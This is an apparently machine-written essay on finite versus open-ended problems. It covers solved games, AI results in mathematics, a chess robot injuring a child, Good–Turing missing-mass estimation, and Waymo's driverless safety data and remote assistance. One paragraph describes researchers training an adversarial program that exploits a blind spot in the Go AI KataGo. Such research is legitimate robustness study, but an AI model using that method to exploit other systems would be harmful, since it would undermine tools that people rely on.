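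Poker is harder to solve by working backward because the players can't see each other's cards. Whether to call a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which depends on how the opponent plays every other hand. Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player version with fixed bet sizes, in which a player can face more than 10¹⁴ different decisions. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes how a program called Cepheus learned the game by playing against itself.

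After each pass through the game, the program works out how much more each action would have earned at each decision than its current strategy, and adds this to a running total called *regret*. On the next pass it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals are −3 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, it never folds, calls a quarter of the time and raises three-quarters of the time. The researchers improved this method by resetting negative totals to zero, so that an action comes back into use as soon as it starts to do better. They ran the program on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

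*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, calls the game "essentially weakly solved" because the computed strategy isn't quite perfect. Even an opponent who knew the strategy could win only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand on average. Luck makes results vary so much that someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years couldn't be confident of telling that gain from zero. The computation also proved that the dealer has an advantage.

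The poker program Cepheus cannot see its opponent's cards, but they always come from a pack of 52. A problem can involve uncertainty without being open-ended, because a planner can prepare for hidden facts and bad luck if it can list every possibility in advance.

| Problem | Positions | Computing effort | What researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | dozens of computers, 1989–2007, with a gap | weakly solved, a draw |
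| Othello | about 10²⁸ | about 1,300 core-years | weakly solved, a draw |
| Rubik's cube | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | about 35 processor-years | 20 moves are always enough |
| Chess endings, up to 7 pieces | about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | a supercomputer and 140 terabytes | strongly solved |
| Heads-up limit hold'em | over 10¹⁴ decisions | 4,800 processors for 68 days | solved to within about a thousandth of a big blind per hand |

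### Finite but out of reach

Full chess and Go are also finite, but nobody has solved either. Takizawa's search covered about one Othello position in 6.6 billion. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so searching the same proportion would mean covering about 10³⁴, ten million billion times as many as he did. He thinks chess may be the next famous game to be weakly solved, but that faster computers might not be enough without new theory. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and even the square root of that number is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

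Machines have nevertheless beaten the best human players at both games for years. In checkers, too, a program called Chinook was much stronger than any human by 1996, 11 years before the game was solved. In Othello, a program beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997, 26 years before Takizawa's 2023 proof.

A proof has to account for moves that a strong player can ignore because they are almost certainly bad. Takizawa found that much of his computing went on positions where one side already seemed to be clearly winning. The program's estimates for these positions were sometimes badly wrong, probably because such positions seldom come up in real games. To handle this, the checkers researchers first assumed that any position with a large enough estimated advantage was won, and outlined the proof on that basis. They then kept raising the threshold until no part of the proof depended on an estimate.

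A program can play better than any human and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program better than any human. Their program got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo didn't detect the threat. It won over 97% of the games, even though amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The checkers solution can't be beaten this way because it has an answer to every line of play, including those that no sensible player would try.

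Most people who want a Go program don't need the guarantee that a complete solution would provide. A program that wins nearly every game against ordinary opponents is good enough for practice or analysis, and takes far less computation than solving the game. It is less satisfactory when someone is looking for weaknesses in the program, or when a single loss would have serious consequences.

### The open problems of 2026

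A mathematical question can also be a finite problem, and an unusual number of these were resolved in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, Ishual's example of an extremely hard finite problem, on 20 November.

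An older estimate shows roughly how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within a century. If that rate is constant, the chance that a given problem is solved in any six months is 1 − 2^(−1/200), or about 0.35%. Among 100 problems, about one would be solved every year and a half. AI Impacts warns that its sample is biased, but no plausible bias would raise the rate to 32 in six months.

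A question can stay open for a century and still need only a finite, even modest, amount of work once someone has the right method. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released on 6 October and estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. These answers also last, so nobody has to prove the Riemann hypothesis again, whereas a driver has to deal with the same junction every morning.

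A question can be precise without being finite. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

The count doesn't show that mathematics is running out of questions, because djbinder's list contains only questions that people had already asked and discussed a great deal. If 32 of them are solved, 68 remain, and the count doesn't include good questions that nobody has asked yet. The solved share is also smaller on a longer list. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions, so about 6% of the problems were fully solved.

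The mathematician Terence Tao says in *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October 2026, that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computation. He adds that there are infinitely many problems, with no limit on their difficulty, so the frontier will always expand.

Infinitely many problems are not enough to keep mathematics going, however, if few of them are worth solving, as Tao (2026) himself pointed out in a post the month before. Anyone can invent a new open problem by asking for some very distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach us nothing. He compares this to a country that is short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Tao worries that people are using up the fruitful problems faster than they find new ones, partly because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a rush to solve it with AI. This would be a real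 shortage of known good questions. But mathematics itself would be nearly finished only if few important questions remained to be found, and answering the known ones quickly doesn't show that few remain.

### A chess robot in Moscow

A machine that plays a finite game must still act in a physical setting. The BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open* describes a video of a robot arm playing chess against the boy in July 2022. The robot had just captured a piece, and when the boy replied with a move, the arm seized his finger. Several adults ran over and eventually freed him. His finger was broken, but he finished the tournament in a cast.

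The rules of chess define how each piece moves and when the game ends, and a program can check every legal move from any position. But the rules don't cover a finger on a square where the robot's arm is about to close its grip. With a full solution of chess, the robot would have played better but still broken the finger.

The accident was foreseeable. Sergei Smagin, a chess federation vice-president, told Russian media that there were safety rules and that the boy had probably broken them in his hurry (The Moscow Times, 2022). Someone had therefore thought about hands near the arm, as Waymo had thought about floods, but the plan relied on a child under time pressure to wait his turn. The federation's president, Sergey Lazarev, also blamed the boy's haste, but *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) quotes him as saying that the operators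 had apparently "overlooked some flaws".

A general fallback would probably have worked better than a rule for the players. An arm that stops whenever anything other than a chess piece is within reach doesn't need separate plans for fingers, sleeves and cups of tea, though it does need to recognise a chess piece. The lack of such a fallback had apparently caused no trouble before, since Smagin said this was the robot's first such incident in 15 years of playing against people.

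## How much risk lies in events not yet seen

The Moscow chess robot's 15 years without such an incident were evidence that accidents were rare, but nobody could tell from that record alone how much risk remained in events that had never happened. Statisticians can estimate something close to that risk from a log of events sorted by kind.

A company with a driverless fleet might log every surprising event, such as a flooded lane or a loose horse. After *n* events, the probability that the next one will be of a kind not in the log is called the *missing mass*. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) defines it as the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

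This is an old problem in zoology. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years in the early 1940s trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect on a return trip. If Corbet caught only one butterfly on that trip, the missing mass would be the probability that it belonged to a new species.

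### Estimating the chance of something new

The company can estimate the probability of kinds of events nobody has seen, because every kind of event in its log was new once. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) derives the estimate by leaving out one event at a time.

1. Take one event out of the log and pretend it hasn't happened yet.
2. Check whether any of the other *n* − 1 events is of the same kind. If none is, the event would have been a new kind.
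3. Put it back, and do the same for every other event.
4. An event counts as new in this test only if its kind occurs exactly once in the log. The share of events that count as new is therefore the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*.

This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher and I. J. Good later published. A little algebra shows why it works. A kind with probability *p* is absent from *n* events with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all kinds. In a log of *n* + 1 events, the same kind occurs exactly once with probability (*n* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing that number by *n* + 1 gives exactly the expected missing mass after *n* events.

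If the company has logged 10,000 events and 400 kinds have occurred exactly once, the missing mass is about 400/10,000, or 4%, so roughly one in 25 of the next events will be of a new kind. This estimate works even if the company doesn't know how many kinds exist, or if there are infinitely many. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that for *n* events the mean squared error is at most 5/(*n* − 2), and cite a sharper limit of 1/*n* from the statistician Herbert Robbins. For 10,000 events, Robbins's limit means a typical error of at most one percentage point.

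That is accurate enough for studying butterflies but rather coarse for assessing safety. A kind of event that makes up one in 20,000 surprises has a 61% chance of not appearing in the log, and it could be fatal.

The estimate also requires independent events, and real ones cluster. One storm might flood fifty roads in an evening. The log would then show fifty floods, so floods wouldn't count as a kind seen once, even though they all came from that one evening. Eriksson has the same difficulty with butterflies, since a collector tends to catch several of a species in one place, and suggests treating days, rather than specimens, as independent. The company could likewise count the kinds that occurred on only one day and divide by the number of days to estimate how many new kinds will appear tomorrow. This still fails if a great many hazards arrive together. A fleet's first earthquake might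 bring them all at once, as in Eriksson's extreme case of an island whose animals all live in one cave, where an explorer finds either all of them or none.

### Finite lists and endless ones

How fast the missing mass falls depends on how the probability is spread over the kinds. In a domain with 1,000 equally likely kinds of surprise, the probability that a given kind is still unseen after *n* events is (1 − 1/1000)ⁿ, or about e^(−*n*/1000). The expected missing mass is the same, about 0.005% after 10,000 events.

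In a domain with infinitely many kinds of event, the *k*-th most common kind might have a probability proportional to *k*^(−*s*) for some *s* above 1. If *s* is 2, the second most common kind is a quarter as likely as the most common, and the third is a ninth as likely. After *n* events, the log probably includes most kinds with a probability above 1/*n*, which are roughly the first *n*^(1/*s*). The total probability of all kinds after the *K*-th shrinks as *K*^(−(*s*−1)), so the missing mass falls roughly as *n*^(−(*s*−1)/*s*). *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives the exact version, which goes back to the mathematician Samuel Karlin.

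Halving the missing mass therefore takes 2^(*s*/(*s*−1)) times as much data, which is 4 times as much if *s* is 2 and 32 times if *s* is 1.25. The table shows the expected missing mass in four domains.

| Events logged | 1,000 equally likely kinds | 1 million equally likely kinds | Infinitely many kinds, *s* = 2 | Infinitely many kinds, *s* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% | 2.2% | 27% |
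| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% | 0.7% | 17% |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 90% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1 million | almost 0 | 37% | 0.07% | 7% |

Berend and Kontorovich point out that the missing mass always tends to zero, even if the list of kinds never ends. It can shrink very slowly, but so can the missing mass of a finite list. After 10,000 events, a domain with a million equally likely kinds still has almost all of its probability in kinds not yet seen, while an endless one with *s* = 2 has less than 1%.

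In both endless domains, the company never stops finding new kinds of surprise, because the number of kinds in its log grows without limit, as *n*^(1/*s*). Even so, the risk that the next surprise is of a new kind can fall.

The company can tell which endless domain it is in by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of all kinds seen. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that this ratio approaches 1/*s* under a power law. With 400 kinds seen once, today's estimate is 4% whether the company has seen 800 kinds in all or only 500. If it has seen 800, the ratio is 0.5, *s* is about 2, and the company would need about 160,000 events to get from 4% to 1%. If it has seen 500, the ratio is 0.8, *s* is about 1.25, and the company would need about 10 million.

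However, the company has to assume that the power law continues beyond its data. Without such an assumption, according to Eriksson, no one can forecast the number of new kinds beyond a certain multiple of the *n* events recorded so far, and that multiple grows only as the logarithm of *n*. Recording 10 million events instead of 10,000 increases it by about three-quarters.

### What counts as a kind

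All these figures depend on how someone sorts the events into kinds. If the company records the exact position of every vehicle, every kind occurs once and the estimate is 100%. If it uses a dozen broad headings, each soon has hundreds of entries and the estimate is zero.

Real lists of unusual driving situations tend to use broad headings. *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of clips of rare driving situations, uses headings such as animals, road debris, work zones and emergency vehicles, and its last heading is for other safety-relevant cases. Like the catch-all column in a decision table, that heading makes the list complete without specifying how to respond to the cases it covers.

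A more useful rule is to count two events as the same kind if the same response is adequate for both. A fallen sofa and a fallen wardrobe are then one kind, while a stop sign on a fixed pole and one in a construction worker's hand are two. The missing mass becomes the probability that the next situation has no suitable precedent in the log. Sorting events this way takes judgement, and engineers who don't notice the difference between two situations will count them as one kind and underestimate the missing mass.

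It also helps to start from a log instead of memory. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how annotators listed about 80 types of rare scenario from their own driving experience. The researchers dropped those their simulator handled badly, such as snow-covered roads and potholes, and kept just over 50. This is a sensible way to build a test, but nobody can use the list to estimate what the annotators forgot, because what people remember isn't a random sample.

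### Measuring the tail on real roads

Waymo has directly measured how rare unusual driving is. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs using fixed rules and AI models that interpret images. They flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, as long-tail driving. Human reviewers kept about 30% of what they flagged, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total, or one mile in about 3,100.

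This figure measures how often driving is unusual, not how often a new kind of event occurs. The dataset sorts its clips into only 11 clusters, including "Others", so it gives no usable count of kinds seen once. At this rate, a fleet that drives a million miles a week would still meet about 320 unusual miles. If each were one event and 4% were of a new kind, the company would log about 13 new kinds a week. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, as saying that what a driver experiences perhaps once in a lifetime happens to the fleet every week or every month.

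Researchers who pool their data still run short of rare cases. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merges 14 driving datasets into one with around a million entries, where ships, geese and police officers are among the rarest objects counted. The merged dataset had too few rare cases, so the paper adds rare cases from Waymo. Police officers aren't especially rare on real roads, so some of the shortage must come from where and how people collect data. Driving more miles on the same routes wouldn't necessarily fix it.

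*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often vehicles depart sharply from expected behaviour in data from the United States, Europe and China. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's next acceleration and the usual spread around that prediction, then counted how often the real acceleration was more than five standard deviations away. Such deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution implies, while a power law predicted close to the observed number. Human and automated driving both had this pattern.

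The exact multiple may be unreliable. A standard bell curve puts one deviation in 1.7 million beyond five standard deviations, so 71,000 times as many would be about 4%. That is the most any distribution can have that far out if the standard deviation is measured correctly, so part of the gap probably exists because the network underestimated the ordinary spread. The broader finding, that a bell curve is a poor guide to extreme driving, seems safe. But it concerns the size of one known quantity, and extrapolating from ordinary braking to violent braking won't reveal unforeseen kinds of events, such as meeting a dog on an invisible leash.

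### Harm is spread differently

A disco ball and a collapsed bridge count equally toward the missing mass, even though the bridge can do far more harm. The company can also use the leave-one-out argument to estimate unseen harm, by adding up the harm done by the kinds seen once and dividing by *n*. If 399 of its 400 such kinds caused delays costing $100 each, and the other caused an injury valued at $1 million, the estimate is about $104 per surprise, of which $100 comes from the injury. If the injury had happened after the log closed, the estimate would have been about $4.

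Koopman makes the same point with lottery tickets. Someone who studied the results of a million Powerball tickets would probably see no prize of a million dollars or more, although those prizes are why people play. The chance that a ticket wins the grand prize is 1 in 292,201,338. He calls a severe crash an inverse lottery win, and calculates that the chance of dying while driving one mile is about the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets.

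His argument about the long tail mainly concerns what happens when engineers fix each problem as it appears. Suppose two companies each run a fleet that has one serious failure per million miles. The first company's failures have ten causes, each occurring once in 10 million miles. The second company's failures have 10,000 causes, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. Both companies permanently fix every cause the first time it occurs. After 100 million miles, the first company has almost certainly fixed all ten. The second has fixed about 100, and 99% of its original risk remains.

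Koopman thinks driving may be like the second fleet, with rare events so thinly spread that finding enough of them is impractical. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) gives an earlier form of the argument, that discovering enough of the unknown hazards could cost too much, even if everything the engineers know about the other hazards suggests that the car is safe. This is possible, but Koopman doesn't measure how thinly the causes are spread. A company could get some evidence by checking whether the serious failures in its own log mostly repeat earlier ones.

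A small unlisted part of driving can also account for most of a car's failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) proposes to measure safety as the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario. Testers divide the car's operational design domain into parts, test each one, and weight the results by how often each part occurs. Suppose the listed parts cover 99% of scenarios, and the car fails in only one in a million of these. If it fails in one in a thousand of the remaining scenarios, about nine-tenths of its failures come from the unlisted 1%.

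An unseen kind of event doesn't always cause a failure, since a car that can stop within the clear distance ahead will handle many obstacles that nobody has logged. A car may also fail at a kind of event that has been logged, and Koopman notes that retraining it on a problem doesn't always work. The missing mass therefore measures how often a fleet has to rely on general abilities instead of precedent, and engineers must test those abilities separately.

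### Too rare to learn from

A machine-learning system may need more than one example of a situation to learn how to handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good–Turing method to cover situations that a system has met fewer than some minimum number of times, as well as those it has never met. The probability that the next event is of a kind seen exactly once is twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by *n*. If 150 kinds have occurred twice in the log of 10,000, this is 3%. Adding the 4% for new kinds gives 7%, the share of the next surprises that will be of kinds seen at most once.

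Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think that rarity itself is the central problem, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. Dangerous moments are so rare, and involve so many variables, that a neural network may learn very little from them even when they are in its data.

A neural network learns by averaging the adjustments computed from many examples. Suppose one example in a million is a dangerous moment that contributes a useful +1, while each ordinary example contributes +1 or −1 at random. In a million examples, the ordinary ones typically add up to about +1,000 or −1,000, which is far larger than the single useful +1. The useful total matches the random one in size only after about a trillion examples, when both are around a million. If engineers could discard the ordinary examples, the first dangerous one would be enough to adjust the network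 in the right direction.

Liu and Feng prove more generally that if dangerous events have probability 10^(−*r*), then under certain assumptions an average over all the data has at least 10^*r* times the variance of one that sets the contributions of ordinary data to zero. They add that the problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car meets fewer dangerous events to learn from.

They suggest three remedies, which engineers can combine. The first is to collect or simulate more dangerous events and train mainly on those, though engineers must first recognise which events matter. The second is to make dangerous situations less frequent, for instance with roadside sensors that detect what the car can't. The third is to build systems that reason better from little data. People usually learn to drive in under a hundred hours, so learning to drive cannot require millions of examples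 of every hazard.

The claim about the long tail is right for a single known hazard, since how hard it is for a network to learn about floods depends on how rare floods are in its data. It is less convincing for the total risk. The two fleets, one with ten causes of failure and the other with 10,000, began with the same failure rate, and only the spread of causes determined how much the repairs helped.

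### The cost of another nine

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described the same slow progress in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He calls the years since a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He says "every single nine is the same amount of work", and that his team got through perhaps two or three in about five years.

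By the estimates of missing mass, each new nine takes about 2,300 more events in the domain with 1,000 equally likely kinds, so a constant amount of data per nine is exactly right there. In the endless domain with *s* = 2, the first nine takes about 50 events, the second about 4,800 and the third about 480,000. Each new nine takes 100 times as many events as the one before, or 100,000 times as many with *s* = 1.25.

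If roads are like either of the endless domains, Karpathy's rule can hold only if engineers become much more productive at each stage. They might, since a growing fleet collects data faster, simulation multiplies it, and better software may solve many kinds of problem at once. But his rule comes from memory, and he was unsure whether his team had achieved two nines or three. He also didn't specify whether the nines are per mile, per trip or per hour. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles has three nines per mile, but only about two per ten-mile trip.

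### New things on the road

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same distribution as the events in the log. If 1% of next year's events will involve things that don't exist yet, next year's missing mass is at least 1%, however long the log is. Moving to another city has a similar effect, because a log from Phoenix contains few events involving snow.

A company can check for this by calculating what share of this year's events are of kinds that don't appear in its log up to last December. If the share is much larger than the Good–Turing estimate, the roads have probably changed, or the fleet has moved to different ones. This test works only in hindsight, but it doesn't require anyone to guess what the new kinds of event will be.

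### Miles without a death

Regulators can avoid sorting events into kinds by counting deaths, injuries or crashes per mile, whatever caused them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles this would take. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, it would complete *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than this, that probability has to be at most 5%, so

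*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The website Driverless Future objected in 2016 that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the 275 million figure to 291 million, which hardly affects the argument.

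Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far more driving. The table gives RAND's figures at 95% confidence. The last row assumes the fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate and allows an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
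| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, and a test fleet of 100 cars would have needed 12.5 years of non-stop driving to cover 275 million. They concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. By 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to answer every question in the table about injuries and crashes, though it doesn't tell us whether the observed rates are lower. It isn't enough to answer the questions about deaths, because even if nobody had died in 200 million miles, we could be only about 89% confident that the fleet's death rate was no higher than that of human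 drivers.

These calculations leave out everything engineers know about a car except its mileage. A contributor to a December 2025 discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* finds it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what people could already claim. If engineers are 90% sure, from their tests and analysis, that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and otherwise think it is double the human rate, then 100 million miles without a death should make them almost 99% sure of the lower rate. They become confident so quickly because they had already ruled out every rate in between, which their tests may not justify.

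The contributor still finds calculations like RAND's useful because they show when a claim of great safety rests on far too little driving. But the calculations describe a best case, since they assume that neither the car nor its surroundings change during the test. Waymo's 200 million miles span many versions of its software, and the older miles are evidence about the current version only to the extent that the older versions drive like it.

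## The safety record of driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) reported on 24 September that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, whoever was at fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It estimates the difference at 841 crashes. It also reported 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

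The table shows roughly how many crashes these percentages stand for. The last four rows are kinds of injury crash.

| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| – between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| – front of one vehicle into back of another | 169 | 88 |
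| – with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| – with no other vehicle or person | 72 | 2 |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99% below the human rate.

These totals include miles driven with older software, but Waymo's earlier updates give a rough idea of how the newer software performs. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, and the same reduction at 220 million miles, up to the end of March (Waymo, 2026). For the figure to stay at 82%, the cars must have had roughly 80% to 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the 50 million miles they drove between April and June.

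### The human benchmark

A fair comparison needs a crash rate for people who drive in similar conditions. Waymo calculates one in four steps.

1. It takes police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate, and official estimates of the miles people drove there. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits somebody has done equally badly, though it would look twice as bad next to a rate of one crash in 200 miles.
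3. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.

Without the third step, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The choice of streets affects the results for individual cities a good deal. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, but its cars have similar rates in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.86. The human benchmark differs much more, at 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

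Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour. Its benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Old cars don't explain much of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. There is no similar crash rate for sober, attentive people, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

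Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately because it has too few miles. Its total is still just short of RAND's minimum of 275 million.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, used a different method and got a similar result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal regulator while human drivers left many real crashes unreported. Waymo adjusts for this difference by raising the human figure, whereas Teoh and colleagues lowered the robotaxi figure. They read the description of each incident and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

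They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of 736 crashes, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, or 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

In Austin, though, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, at 3.6 crashes per million miles against 3.48. (The summary in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%.) Waymo's rate is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

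The two analyses found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, though their rates differ. Teoh and colleagues count 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Waymo's own figures are 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Its rates are more than twice as high because it includes every alleged injury and corrects for unreported ones.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from the fact that nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't be the main reason, because Waymo finds about the same reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

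Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a fleet "safe", since the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They also warn that their result may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate. According to IIHS, no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for Tesla. The US reports don't cover driving in China. The best evidence on driverless safety therefore concerns one company in a few warm American cities.

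### How the cars manage without a complete plan

TechSpot notes that cars like Waymo's operate without a driver only in specific, mapped areas. In California, Waymo needs official approval to extend its operational design domain. In November 2025, the state approved an extension that added areas including San Diego and Sacramento and allowed a new vehicle, the Ojai (Waymo, 2026). The cities in Waymo's safety comparison get hardly any snow, so neither its cars nor the human drivers they are compared with had to deal with it.

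A detailed map gives the car the lanes and traffic lights in advance, so the car has to work out only what is different today. Maps don't show people or most obstacles, so for these the car relies on models trained on data to recognise road users and predict how they will move. Such a model can respond to a child it has never encountered without a separate rule for that child.

The low number of pedestrian crashes suggests that this works well, but the crash record doesn't show how much is due to the ability to generalise and how much to simple attentiveness. A computer doesn't drink, text or get tired. Attentiveness probably explains much of the 96% reduction at junctions, because red lights and oncoming cars are among the first things anyone would plan for. In another study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Their software avoided all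 the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but the crashes were of kinds that people already have.

### People on call

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February, or about one for every 43 cars in a fleet of 3,000 that drove over four million miles a week. Waymo's letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) says that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines, and that their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer normally arrives within seconds, and the car may reject it. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies.

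The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies it covers refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests means little because so many resolve on their own, but that seems a better reason to also publish the number of requests answered than to publish neither figure.

Waymo's staffing limits how much help people can give its cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or less than 11 seconds for each mile the fleet drives. The true figure is lower because they must spend some of that time waiting for requests. They clearly aren't driving the cars, but a few seconds of advice could still decide whether a stuck car gets moving.

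Tesla allows its remote staff more control. In its letter to the senator, it says they may drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training.

Remote advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car could have rejected the advice but didn't.

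Several companies design their cars to stop safely, usually at the side of the road, if the car loses its connection to the assistants. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without the assistants' help.

### When every car asks at once

These fallbacks came under strain in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had planned for dark lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops, but a car would sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. In a statement quoted by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the surge in requests created a backlog. Cars blocked busy junctions while they waited for answers. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull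 over, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

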